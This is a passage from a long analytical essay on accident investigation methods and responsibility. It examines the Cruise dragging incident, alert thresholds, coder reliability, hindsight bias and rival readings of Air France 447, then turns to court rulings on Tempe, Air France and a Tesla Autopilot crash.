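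The Cruise car stopped within two seconds with the woman underneath. Its body had blocked much of the lidar's view of her, and the software wrongly diagnosed an impact from the side. Cruise told federal regulators that the software was designed to pull out of traffic after some kinds of crash, and that because of this error the car had moved off "rather than remaining stationary" (Fortune, 2023). It waited about a twentieth of a second before moving. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car halted because a wheel was spinning against her body, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement without identifying the cause. Without the wheel spin, the car might have gone on for 100 feet.

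Cruise's remote assistants, who worked in Arizona for a contractor, connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, saw the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps. The car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait for remote staff before moving. Waiting would block traffic, something San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for, but in this case about ten seconds might have been enough.

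The assistants' knowledge then spread slowly. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team in San Francisco rated it as minor, apparently because the remote centre had described it that way. The team raised the rating to major after two hours. Crisis staff first stated clearly in a message among themselves at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, that the car had moved forward with the woman under it. They had learned this by retrieving the remote centre's data themselves. Koopman found no explanation for the gap. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors had done so.

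Cruise's dealings with regulators were different because by then more than 100 people at the company knew about the dragging. According to Luu's summary of the law firm's report, the company planned to disclose it by playing the full video. In the meeting with NHTSA, technical trouble kept the relevant part from playing, and the employees did not describe it. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video that day but left the dragging out of its written report and out of another report ten days after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that Cruise had not told it either, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

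An analyst could list the failed video as an incomplete transaction, like the one between Arizona and San Francisco. That label is too mild for the written reports. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, prosecutors announced that the company had accepted responsibility for a false record and would pay a $500,000 fine. The people who approved the report had the information that the incident team lacked.

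Cruise also recalled the software for all 950 of its driverless systems. The recall addressed the collision detection that had made the car pull over, but it could not fix the slow handover between Cruise's staff.

### What graded and earlier alerts could change

One way to ease the threshold problem is to use two thresholds. Suppose the detector in the table above gives a quiet caution at the lowest threshold and a loud warning at the highest. In a million checks it issues about 98 warnings, 90 per cent of them true. It also issues about 1,000 cautions, which catch 11 or 12 hazards that the high threshold alone would miss.

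However, only about one caution in 90 is true. A driver who learns this from experience may stop looking at cautions and miss the extra hazards they flag. Graded alerts therefore preserve trust in the loud warning more reliably than they get weak signals noticed. They could still help an operator who is not busy and can easily check a caution. At Tempe, the driver's main task was to watch the road, and even a caution that was usually false would have prompted her to do that.

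Alerting drivers earlier involves the same trade-off. Jones points out in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that a driver with more time and distance is more likely to avoid a hazard. But an earlier alert is also more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor was wrong or the danger passes by itself. Frequent unnecessary alerts reduce drivers' trust in the system.

Another proposal is to display how confident the automation is. This would have been informative at Tempe, where the software kept changing its classification of what it was tracking. It would probably have helped less with the Cruise car, which more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane because the software predicted that she would be gone in time. That prediction was correct, but it did not take the Nissan into account. A high confidence figure would therefore have been misleading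 about the danger.

Messages about compensation have an advantage over all of these because they can rely on direct measurement instead of inference from uncertain evidence. On China Airlines flight 006, the wheel angle showed how close the autopilot was to its limit. Turbulence might still trigger needless messages, but a designer could reduce these by requiring the correction to last several seconds first. The wheel on flight 006 stayed at or near its limit for about a minute.

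## Can awareness be reconstructed from an investigation report?

A flight recorder can prove that a control wheel was 22.9 degrees off centre, as on China Airlines flight 006, but not whether the captain was aware of it. Claims about awareness in a reanalysis are based on reports that other people wrote after the event. How far to trust these claims depends on whether different analysts would get the same result from the same report, whether the result is true of the event, and whether it adds anything to the report. A method can meet one of these criteria and fail another, since analysts who share a mistake will agree with each other, and an accurate network may only repeat the investigators' findings as a diagram.

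### How closely analysts agree

Salmon and colleagues reported 91 per cent agreement between their third analyst and the other two on the concepts in the Air France 447 networks, and 75 per cent on the missing concepts. They thought the second figure was lower because the task was new to them, and that a clearer definition would raise it. All three analysts had long experience with the method, so these figures are a poor guide to how well an ordinary accident investigator would do.

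The lower figure matters more, because the argument that the whole system lost awareness depends mainly on what was missing. Salmon and colleagues did not compare the links the analysts drew, though they met little disagreement when they settled the final networks. Fifty concepts allow 1,225 possible links, so two analysts could choose the same concepts and still draw quite different networks. The study also reports no agreement figure for the labels "absent", "inappropriate", "incomplete" and "misunderstood", which the list of 15 failures relies on.

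A percentage of agreement also depends on the formula used, which is not reported. If two analysts each list 20 missing concepts and have 15 in common, they agree on 75 per cent of each list but only 60 per cent of the 25 different concepts listed in total.

Raw percentages overstate agreement as well, because coders sometimes agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

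Kappa is 1 when coders agree completely and 0 when they do no better than chance. Suppose two analysts each mark 90 terms on a list of 100 as in use. Even if both chose at random, they would agree on about 82 per cent of the terms (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Agreement of 91 per cent would then give a kappa of only (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Nobody can calculate kappa this way for the Air France networks, because the analysts picked concepts out of free text and there is no count of the terms that all of them passed over.

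The correction for chance agreement suits Plant's check on her Kegworth coding better, because each segment had to be schema, action or world. Three coders classified 33 segments, and their agreement ranged from 80 to 86 per cent. If they used the three categories equally often, chance agreement would be one third and kappa would be 0.70 to 0.79. If 60 per cent of the segments were world and the rest divided evenly, kappa would be 0.64 to 0.75. These values are respectable, but with only 33 segments, an observed rate of 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 64 to 90 per cent. The categories are also broad. Two coders can agree that the commander's belief about the smoke was a schema but disagree about which aircraft he had learned it on, a point on which Plant's account differs from the official report.

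The evidence is thinner for AcciMap and related methods, and the comparison of eight methods on the Tempe crash found little sign that different analysts would reach the same result with most of them. Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systemic accident analysis*, attribute the lack of reliability in several such methods to their qualitative nature. An analyst drawing an AcciMap decides what counts as a decision, which level it belongs on and which arrows to draw, and analysts can differ on each of these choices. Underwood and Waterson also interviewed 42 safety specialists from ten countries, and 38 per cent raised the need for empirical validation, including six of the ten human factors experts. They used a convenience sample, so these figures show that the concern exists in the profession but not how common it is.

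### From the words in a report to what someone knew

Even perfect agreement would not show that the networks were accurate. An investigation authority writes its report to explain a crash and help prevent another, and it leaves out much of what the crew were attending to at each moment. Other pressures affect what investigators look at. In Underwood and Waterson's interviews, 45 per cent of participants, including five of the nine full-time accident investigators, said that the need to hold someone accountable influenced how they analysed accidents.

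Even a word-for-word record can be altered before an analyst uses it. Salmon and colleagues open their paper with an extract from the cockpit recording, taken from the magazine *Popular Mechanics*. In it, the captain returns and asks, "What the hell are you doing?" In the official translation, reproduced by Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017) in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, he says, "Er, what are you (doing)?" The magazine also attributes the words "Left seat taking control!" to the pilot flying, who was in the right-hand seat. Salmon and colleagues describe the takeover correctly in their own account of the flight, so the error probably did not affect the networks. Oliver and colleagues found so many errors and embellishments in published accounts of the crash that they used only the official material and a book by an A330 pilot.

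A more basic problem is that a concept's appearance in a report does not prove that anyone had it in mind. Shortly after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot not flying read out "alternate law" from the screen, a mode in which the computers no longer prevented a stall. Salmon and colleagues included the change to alternate law in their network for this phase, but also listed it among the phase's missing concepts. They did the same with the angle of attack.

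A defender can explain this by pointing out that the network covers the whole system, and the computers were using both items even if the pilots were not. But then a concept's presence in the network is no evidence that any person was aware of it, and the official report had described the pilot only as "not necessarily aware" of the mode change. He may have understood what the words meant and forgotten under pressure, or he may have been reading a list without taking it in, and no coding rule can establish which.

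Nobody could ask him, because the whole crew had died. Survivors are a better source, but their memories can be incomplete or wrong. The first officer at Kegworth could not remember which readings had led him to name the right-hand engine as the faulty one, and the crew of the *Vincennes* remembered the aircraft descending when the ship's recordings showed that it had not.

### Hindsight and the choice of what was missing

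Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was once it is known. An analyst who knows that flight 447 stalled will notice every sentence about the stall. The pilots were dealing with a rolling aircraft, a series of fault messages, a noisy altitude alert and a possible overspeed, and didn't know which of these would matter. The bias can affect both which facts an analyst selects and her judgment that the crew should have known them. A list of missing concepts is especially vulnerable to it because it consists of those two judgments. The analysts also inherit the bias of the investigators, who knew the outcome when they wrote the sentences that the analysts coded.

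Comparing crashes with ordinary flights would help, because an item that is also missing from most safe flights does little to explain a crash. Suppose analysts found unsettled roles between co-pilots before nine crashes in ten, but also on eight safe flights in ten. Finding unsettled roles on another flight would then raise the odds of a crash by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. To analysts who studied only the crashes, unsettled roles would look like a cause of nearly every one.

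Evidence from before the accident is much less affected by hindsight. Oliver and colleagues note that most other flights in the area that night diverted round the worst of the weather. Those crews did not know what would happen to flight 447, so their decisions are a fair standard for judging its crew's delay. Air France captains had also reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed caused by pitot tube icing on A330s and A340s between May 2008 and March 2009. In two of the reports, they warned that such events could be destabilising because they were hard to diagnose. Some people could therefore see the risk at the time, whether or not the co-pilots had it in mind.

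Analysts also tend to find the kinds of causes their theory describes. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight relied on a "complex linear model", in which several lines of causes combine to produce the accident, and the factors to consider were generally people, technology, organisation and information. They concluded that the causes found in an investigation reflect the assumptions of its model, and that those causes then become the problems people try to fix. They studied only manuals, so they did not measure how far experienced investigators depart from them. Leveson (2004) had warned that an accident model can filter out some events and conditions, though a good one can also make analysts consider factors that people often omit.

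Flight 447 illustrates the effect because nearly everyone who has analysed it has used the same evidence. At a forum in August 2012, the BEA's representatives attributed the crash mainly to the aircraft leaving its safe limits "through the crew losing situation awareness", according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Salmon and colleagues, who study transactions, found failed transactions. Cherry (2025), in *Authority, Emotion, and Communication Breakdown*, applied theories of conversation and emotion regulation to the voice transcript and found a breakdown of authority and emotional control. These findings are compatible, and all of them may be partly right. But an analyst using any of these theories was likely to find the kind of failure it describes.

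Reiman and Rollenhagen argue that a major accident ought to show that the prevailing safety theory was wrong, yet people often explain the accident afterwards as fitting that theory. Distributed situation awareness is open to the same criticism. Salmon and colleagues report that Griffin, Young and Stanton, after analysing the Kegworth crash, concluded that failed transactions lie at the root of all adverse aviation events. Since any exchange that would have helped can count as an absent transaction, it is hard to imagine an accident that could disprove this conclusion.

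### Three readings of Air France 447

Comparing how several theories explain the same crash makes it easier to judge whether a reanalysis adds anything to the official report. Leveson set out her theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, aiming to make the understanding of accidents less subjective. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a pilot, a computer, an airline or a regulator, gives instructions to the process it controls and receives feedback. It acts on a model of the current state of that process, and accidents happen when its actions fail to keep the process within safe limits, often because the model is wrong. Leveson published the theory five years before flight 447 crashed, so a STAMP analysis of the crash has to apply it to later evidence.

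Oliver and colleagues start from organisational limits, or what an organisation can do with its current abilities. They call a limit endogenous if it comes from the skills and knowledge of the people or organisation concerned, and exogenous if something outside imposes it. For a pilot, the computers that prevent a stall are an exogenous limit. They arranged the cockpit recording, the flight data, the official commentary and the pilot's book side by side in a table of 118 rows and more than 23,000 words. Each of the three researchers marked the points at which something exceeded a limit, and they then discussed their judgments until they agreed. They do not report how often they had agreed before the discussion.

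| Reading | What fails | What it brings out on flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed situation awareness | Exchanges between agents | Which person or device lacked which item, and who could have supplied it |
| STAMP (applied here to the official evidence) | Control and feedback | Which organisation should have acted on reports of iced tubes |
| Organisational limits | The ability to meet demands | How one exceeded limit led to the next, and how automation had reduced the pilots' practice |

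All three readings attribute the pilots' confusion partly to the aircraft. In each, the computers withdrew stall protection when the pilots were poorly placed to notice. The agreement between these readings is weaker support than it looks because, as Oliver and colleagues point out, virtually every account of the crash uses the same official material, so a mistake there would turn up in all three.

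The readings differ most on the pitot tubes. The list of failed transactions covers only the aircraft, whereas Oliver and colleagues go back to July 2008, when Air France reported the icing problem to Airbus. Airbus replied that pilots should follow the unreliable airspeed procedure and avoid areas where icing was a risk. By April 2009 Air France had decided to fit a newer type of tube to its long-haul A330s and A340s as soon as it could get the parts. The first batch arrived six days before the crash, and flight 447 still had the old ones. In the meantime, everyone relied on the crews to compensate for the tubes' failings. A STAMP analyst would ask who was responsible for checking that crews could do this, and whether the incident reports had reached them. That is a useful question, but the facts needed to answer it come from the official investigation.

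The organisational-limits reading also accounts better for the sequence of events, because a list of separate exchanges does not show how the problems escalated. The ice overwhelmed the tube heaters, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had hardly ever done so. The resulting climb took the aircraft beyond its safe limits, and it then fell so fast that the instruments became erratic. The published list of failed transactions leaves out the steering bars, called flight directors. Oliver and colleagues calculate that these were visible for about two minutes in total and indicated a climb for at least 75 per cent of that time.

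They are also more critical of the pilot flying. They write that his response caused the stall, and that the aircraft was in no immediate danger until he moved the stick. Salmon and colleagues consider it inappropriate to point to the aircrew alone. The two accounts use the same evidence but rely on theories that differ on what counts as an explanation.

Most of what Oliver and colleagues add to the official report comes from outside it. They place the crash among other accidents in which crews lost control of an aircraft. According to the airline association IATA, 37 fatal accidents of this kind killed 1,242 people between 2010 and 2014, accounting for 43 per cent of all deaths in commercial aviation. Unlike most types of accident, these had not become rarer over time. Oliver and colleagues argue that automation may be part of the reason, because it keeps pilots so safely within limits that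 they get no practice flying near them. One crash cannot establish this, but other researchers can check the claim across many flights.

### What defenders can say

Salmon and colleagues concede much of the criticism, describing their networks as snapshots that may be incomplete or inaccurate. Oliver and colleagues defend the use of official reports. They acknowledge that these reports can reflect political pressures, but suggest that safety-critical fields may be less prone to this and note that aircraft automatically record a great deal in normal operation.

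Another defence is that the method, like Hutchins's study of the cockpit, relies on what people say and do and what displays show, so it does not require access to anyone's thoughts. This defence works well for absent and inappropriate transactions. Investigators could establish from the data that the tubes supplied false speeds and that there was no message about them. But the defence is poor for misunderstood transactions, because they are defined by how the receiver interpreted a message that arrived.

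Hindsight is also less of a problem for an engineer redesigning a cockpit than for someone deciding whether to blame a pilot. Blame depends on what the pilot could reasonably have known, but the engineer can ask what information would have saved the aircraft, and she needs to know the outcome to answer. She still has to weigh the false alarms that any new message would bring.

Underwood and Waterson cite studies whose authors reported that systemic methods yielded insights missing from the official reports. Those authors were judging a method they had chosen and applied themselves. A stronger test of added value would be to give the official report to one group of safety managers and the report plus the reanalysis to another, then have independent judges rate the remedies each group proposed.

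### Tests that could settle it

Researchers could measure the effect of hindsight directly through blind coding. They would cut off each flight's record before the outcome, mix crashes with safe flights, and ask analysts to list the missing concepts without knowing which flights crashed. If the lists for the safe flights were as long and similar in content, missing concepts would explain little about why aircraft crash. The 13 earlier cases in which an A330 or A340 lost its airspeed readings in cruise would suit this test, but cockpit voice recorders overwrite themselves, so recordings from safe flights seldom survive.

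A simulator avoids that difficulty. In his doctoral thesis, Griffin (2010) modelled accidents as networks of information. He applied Bayesian mathematics, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in, to historical data to study how errors spread and how barriers stop them. He then applied the resulting predictions to a flight simulator study "in an attempt of validation". Griffin, Young and Stanton (2015) later presented this work as a book, *Human factors models for aviation accident analysis and prevention*. Predictions made in advance are better evidence for a model than explanations fitted afterwards, but a model could predict correctly where errors spread and still be wrong about what a particular pilot knew. Von Thaden (2005), in *Distributed Information Behavior Among Flight Crews in a Simulated Environment*, also used simulated flights, to develop and begin validating a framework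 for how crews handle information between them.

Testing the reconstruction itself would take a different design, in which a crew flies a simulated emergency and researchers pause it several times to ask each pilot about the speed, the flight mode and what the other pilot is doing. An investigator who has not seen the answers then writes a report from the recordings alone. Analysts code the report, and the researchers count how often the analysts mark a concept as present when the pilot did not know it, or as missing when the pilot did. The pauses might prompt a pilot to check something, so some crews should fly without them. No such comparison supports the Air France or Kegworth analyses.

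Language models could make it practical to code hundreds of reports blind. For a famous accident such as flight 447, however, a model's training data may include the outcome and even the published networks, so removing the last pages of the report would not make the coding blind. Two runs of the same model are also not independent coders, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. Unpublished reports of simulated flights would be a fairer test, because they could not have been in the training data and researchers could check the model's coding against the pilots' own answers.

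## Does the move from operator to system settle who is responsible?

An analyst who correctly reconstructs an accident learns which information failed to reach someone who needed it, but not whether anyone deserves blame or should be held liable. Salmon and colleagues move quickly from explaining the failure to assigning blame. They state that the truck driver's loss of awareness at Kerang was the system's fault, not his, and ask how anyone can blame him when it was up to the system to support him.

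### The argument in four steps

Their two papers on lost awareness contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Awareness arises from interactions between people and equipment, so it belongs to the system.
2. The interactions that failed in these accidents involved machines and organisations as well as the operator.
3. It is therefore wrong to name one person's lost awareness as the cause.
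4. Remedies should therefore address the system and not the person.

The claim that awareness belongs to the system is partly a definition. Salmon and colleagues write that in most meaningful contexts one person cannot hold situation awareness alone, and therefore cannot lose it alone. That inference is doubtful, since one person can end a conversation that takes two to hold. And if the system loses awareness by definition, it does so in every accident, even one in which all the instruments worked and the pilot was drunk, so saying that the system lost awareness cannot clear a particular operator.

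Whether machines and organisations took part in the failures is a question of fact, and the evidence varies between accidents. Eight of the 15 failures listed for Air France 447 involve equipment, but the list does not include the airline or the manufacturer as an agent. The case against the organisation is stronger at Tempe, because Uber had switched off a braking system that could well have saved Elaine Herzberg.

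Salmon and colleagues write that an individual's lost awareness "cannot possibly be labelled as the cause of an accident". If they mean the only cause, they are right, but the official reports on Kegworth and Tempe had already listed several. If they mean that it cannot be one of the causes, their premises do not support them, since a dropped match is still a cause of a fire even if dry grass is another. Masys (2008) took the idea further in *Pilot error*. He noted that surveys had attributed 70 per cent of aviation incidents to crew error, and argued that causes are "de-centered", or spread through a network of people and machines. But even when causes are spread out, one person's action can make far more difference than the rest.

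The step to remedies is doubtful even at Kerang. After the collision the crossing got boom gates, brighter lights, rumble strips and active advance warning signs. Salmon and colleagues regard this as an attempt to fix the driver with more warnings. Yet they also fault the system because a low risk rating had delayed full boom barriers there. Most people would call a boom gate a change to the system, since it can stop a driver who has not noticed the lights. Salmon and colleagues could fairly reply that the authorities also needed to deal with the risk rating and the failure to share information about near misses. But a remedy does not have to match the cause. An engineer may change the crossing because crossings are easier to change than drivers, even if she thinks the driver was entirely to blame.

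### Cause, blame and liability

Much of the difficulty comes from treating causation, blame and liability as one question. A causal explanation identifies what made a difference to the outcome. Moral blame depends on whether a person should have acted differently, given what she knew and could do. Legal liability depends on whether the evidence against the defendant before the court satisfies the rule for a particular offence or claim.

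Causing harm, deserving blame and owing damages are different things. A pilot who follows a false instrument may cause a crash and deserve no blame. A driver who watches television for an hour at the wheel and hits nobody has been as careless as one who does the same and kills someone, but has caused no harm. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe damages even if nobody proves it was careless.

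In Salmon and colleagues' imagined cross-examination of a doctor, the barrister ends by asking the jury how the system could lead to the patient's death and what lessons to learn. Those are good questions for an inquiry, but a criminal jury has to decide whether the defendant committed the offences charged. The real truck driver faced 11 counts of culpable driving causing death and eight of negligently causing serious injury, and the jury could acquit him of all of them without taking a view on where awareness resides.

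### Has the pendulum swung too far?

People sometimes lose track of things in a system that is working well. If a car gives a clear, early warning and the driver misses it because they chose to wear headphones, an analyst can still record a failed transaction and say that the system lost awareness. That description is harmless, but it does not help anyone decide whether to redesign the warning or deal with the driver.

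Some researchers think their own field has given too little weight to the individual's part in accidents. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who Moved My (Swiss) Cheese?*, warned that the field might have gone too far in moving from blaming operators to looking for failures in management, whether or not these explain much. The title refers to the psychologist James Reason's picture of an organisation's defences as slices of cheese whose holes occasionally line up. Fedota and Parasuraman (2009), in *Neuroergonomics and Human Error*, argued for continuing to study error in the individual, including the brain activity that accompanies mistakes.

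The warning has some force, because an investigator who keeps going back in time will always find a decision by a manager, and earlier decisions tend to have a weaker connection with the crash. But the pendulum image implies that investigators who give more attention to the organisation must give less to the operator, and the official reports on Kegworth, Air France 447 and Tempe covered both. Five famous accidents cannot show whether investigators in general now neglect operators, which would require examining hundreds of ordinary reports.

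Another objection is that talking about "the system" can hide people who made identifiable decisions. Somebody at Uber decided to put one person in each test car instead of two. Saying that the system lost awareness puts that manager in the same category as the driver and the radar. Salmon and colleagues intend the opposite, because they suspect that blaming operators suits designers and managers, who can remove the faulty person and carry on as before. But they also tell investigators to ask why awareness failed and not who lost it, and an analyst who never asks who lost it can easily leave out the manager too.

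### Just culture and the moral crumple zone

Airlines and regulators have a compromise known as just culture. The European Union's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents describes it as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Staff are protected in this way because those who expect punishment stop reporting their mistakes. Punishing operators can therefore create new absent transactions, in which the organisation does not receive the warnings it needs.

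To decide whether an action was acceptable, managers often ask whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same in that situation. This test does not always settle the matter. Uber caught 18 of its drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year, so the safety driver at Tempe was hardly unique, but the conduct was still a violation. Just culture supports the argument when a display has misled an operator, but it gives much less protection to an operator who knowingly breaks a safety rule.

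The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the other well-known reply in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame despite having had only limited control, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Air France 447 was one of her cases.

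Her idea survives the objection that operators sometimes fail, because an operator can be at fault and still take more than a fair share of the blame. But to show that this has happened, we need some view of what a fair share would have been. A diagram of failed exchanges does not show what share is fair, and courts have had to work it out by other means.

### The courts

The cases most directly relevant to the argument concern Tempe, Air France 447 and a later Autopilot crash in Florida that resembles the one at Williston.

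| Case | Who was before the court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2023 | The safety driver | Guilty plea to endangerment |
| Air France 447, 2023 | Air France and Airbus | Acquittal |
| Air France 447, appeal, 2026 | Air France and Airbus | Conviction for involuntary manslaughter |
| *Benavides v. Tesla*, 2025 | Tesla | Tesla 33 per cent responsible, the driver 67 per cent |

### Tempe: a conviction without a finding on cause

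Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) agreed to review the case only to the extent needed to decide on charges. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that she did not explain why. According to Fortune (2019), she did say that the police should investigate the driver further.

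Prosecutors later charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the new offence would count as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to KTNV.

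To prove negligent homicide in Arizona, prosecutors must show that the defendant caused a death. Endangerment requires only that the defendant recklessly exposed someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Because the charge was changed to endangerment, no court had to decide how much Vasquez's inattention contributed to Herzberg's death, or whether the disabled braking also contributed. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so their claim produced no finding on the company's share either.

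Of the three cases, this one looks most like a moral crumple zone. Vasquez, the person closest to the machine, was convicted, while Uber, which had disabled the braking and removed the second crew member, faced no charge. This does not show that Vasquez took blame that belonged to Uber. The evidence that she was not watching the road was strong, and without the prosecutor's reasons, nobody can tell whether the prosecutor thought Uber had done nothing wrong or only that its conduct was not criminal.

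### Air France 447: opposite verdicts on the same flight

The French courts did have to rule on cause. In April 2023 the trial court found that Air France and Airbus had made mistakes, but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash. It acquitted both companies of manslaughter but accepted that they were civilly liable for the same mistakes (Bir, 2026, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*).

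The prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped in 2023, but they then appealed and sought convictions at the end of an eight-week hearing in late 2025. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the trial court had overlooked "the existence of the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". The appeal court held that Airbus had underestimated the trouble with the speed sensors and had not properly informed the crews flying its aircraft, and that Air France had failed to train its pilots for such an event and to inform them adequately.

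The judges' reasoning is close to the argument from distributed awareness. They accepted that the pilots might have made errors, but attributed any errors to what the companies had failed to tell or teach them. But the judges relied on exchanges from months or years before the flight, so a reanalysis limited to the cockpit would have given them little useful evidence.

The court also went further than the evidence on causes alone could justify. It called the two companies "solely and entirely responsible", and Madec said nothing could be held against the pilots. In the official simulation, the aircraft hardly changed altitude when nobody touched the controls, and the crews in 13 similar incidents all kept their aircraft within safe limits. The pilots' inputs plainly made a difference. The court's statement makes sense as a judgment about responsibility, on the ground that people do not deserve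 blame for mishandling an emergency their employer has not prepared them for. Someone can agree with that and still think most other crews would have survived.

The conviction also did not settle who within the companies was responsible. WTOP News' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) quotes Nelson Marinho, who lost his son and wants prison sentences for the executives of the time. The case concerned the companies as institutions, so it could not lead to prison sentences. An Associated Press investigation had found that Airbus knew of problems with this type of tube from at least 2002. Attributing that knowledge to "Airbus" leaves out which people there knew, much as attributing it to "the system" would.

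Both companies have said they will appeal, and Airbus plans to ask France's highest court to re-examine the legal issues. The physical course of the flight has been known since 2012. The two courts disagreed about when one party's omission counts as the cause of another's mistake, and a more detailed network would not have resolved that disagreement.

### Benavides: a driver who admitted fault and a company that still had to pay

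On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the 45 mph limit the car had set for that road, and was doing 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction with a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

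The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts that both sides accepted. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked vehicle, but it sounded no alert about them and did not brake. McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed, and that watching the road was his job. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

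Unlike the Williston investigators, the court had a record of earlier trips. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and using Autopilot again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not train him or significantly restrict his use of the system. This is good evidence that the exchange between Tesla and McGee failed, because Tesla had the information and could have acted on it.

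Judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request to rule that McGee was the only substantial cause. Under Florida law, a claimant must show that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only or main cause. McGee's admission that he had failed in his duty therefore did not clear Tesla. She thought the evidence allowed a jury to find that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent, and that Tesla had let them use it on roads where it was unlikely to work well.

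The claim was weakest on whether the crash would have happened without Autopilot. One of the plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed even without it, and that other drivers run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Bloom replied that the plaintiffs did not have to rule this out with certainty to get to trial.

Florida law also limits hindsight, whereas an analyst of transactions can list as absent any message that would have helped. Under one of the state's two tests, a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative existed that would have reduced the risk, and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under the theory, an unread warning is a failed transaction, but Florida courts generally hold that the poor wording of a warning nobody read cannot have caused the harm. They make an exception where the manufacturer's own failure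 kept the person from reading it.

In August 2025 the jury found that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett noted, and put Tesla's share at 33 per cent. It awarded 129 million dollars in compensation, of which Tesla owed about 43 million, and added 200 million to punish the company, according to Michigan Public (2025). McGee had already settled and was not a defendant. The plaintiffs had needed a forensic expert to recover crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having, which illustrates how hard it is to prove what information a system had when one party holds the records.

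The percentages are a jury's judgment of fault, not a measurement of causes. The punitive award, nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation, reflects the jury's view of the company's conduct and has little to do with how much Autopilot contributed to the crash. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury placed no blame on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

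Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026), *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to overturn it, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not any defect (Curley (2026), *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supports Tesla, objecting that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang (2026), *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs respond that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley (2026), *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

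Even if the verdict stands, it may help few drivers. Most people who have died in crashes involving Autopilot were at the wheel, as Joshua Brown was. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most American states, a driver whom a jury finds 67 per cent at fault collects nothing. In those states, Tesla would have owed nothing if the same car and the same inattention had led to the driver's death instead of a bystander's.

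## What was changed after the accidents, and whether it worked

Courts usually take years to rule on an accident, so investigators, regulators and companies have to decide what to change before then. After Kegworth, Air France 447, Williston and Tempe, some changes involved training or disciplining operators. Others dealt with exchanges between people and equipment, or with organisations and their rules.

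| Aimed at | Recommendation or change | Who made it | Whether adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Teach pilots to use vibration gauges to identify a failing engine (Kegworth) | British investigators | Broader American training material on engine failures appeared in 2009 |
| Operators | Suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly stop paying attention | Tesla, after a federal inquiry | Yes, in the recall of December 2023 |
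| Exchanges | Make each pilot's control inputs apparent to the other (Air France 447) | Salmon and colleagues | Not on the A330, though some other aircraft have linked sidesticks |
| Exchanges | Fit a newer type of pitot tube (Air France 447) | Air France | Under way before the crash |
| Exchanges | Detect inattention better than steering-wheel torque can (Williston) | NTSB | Partly: Tesla also uses a cabin camera |
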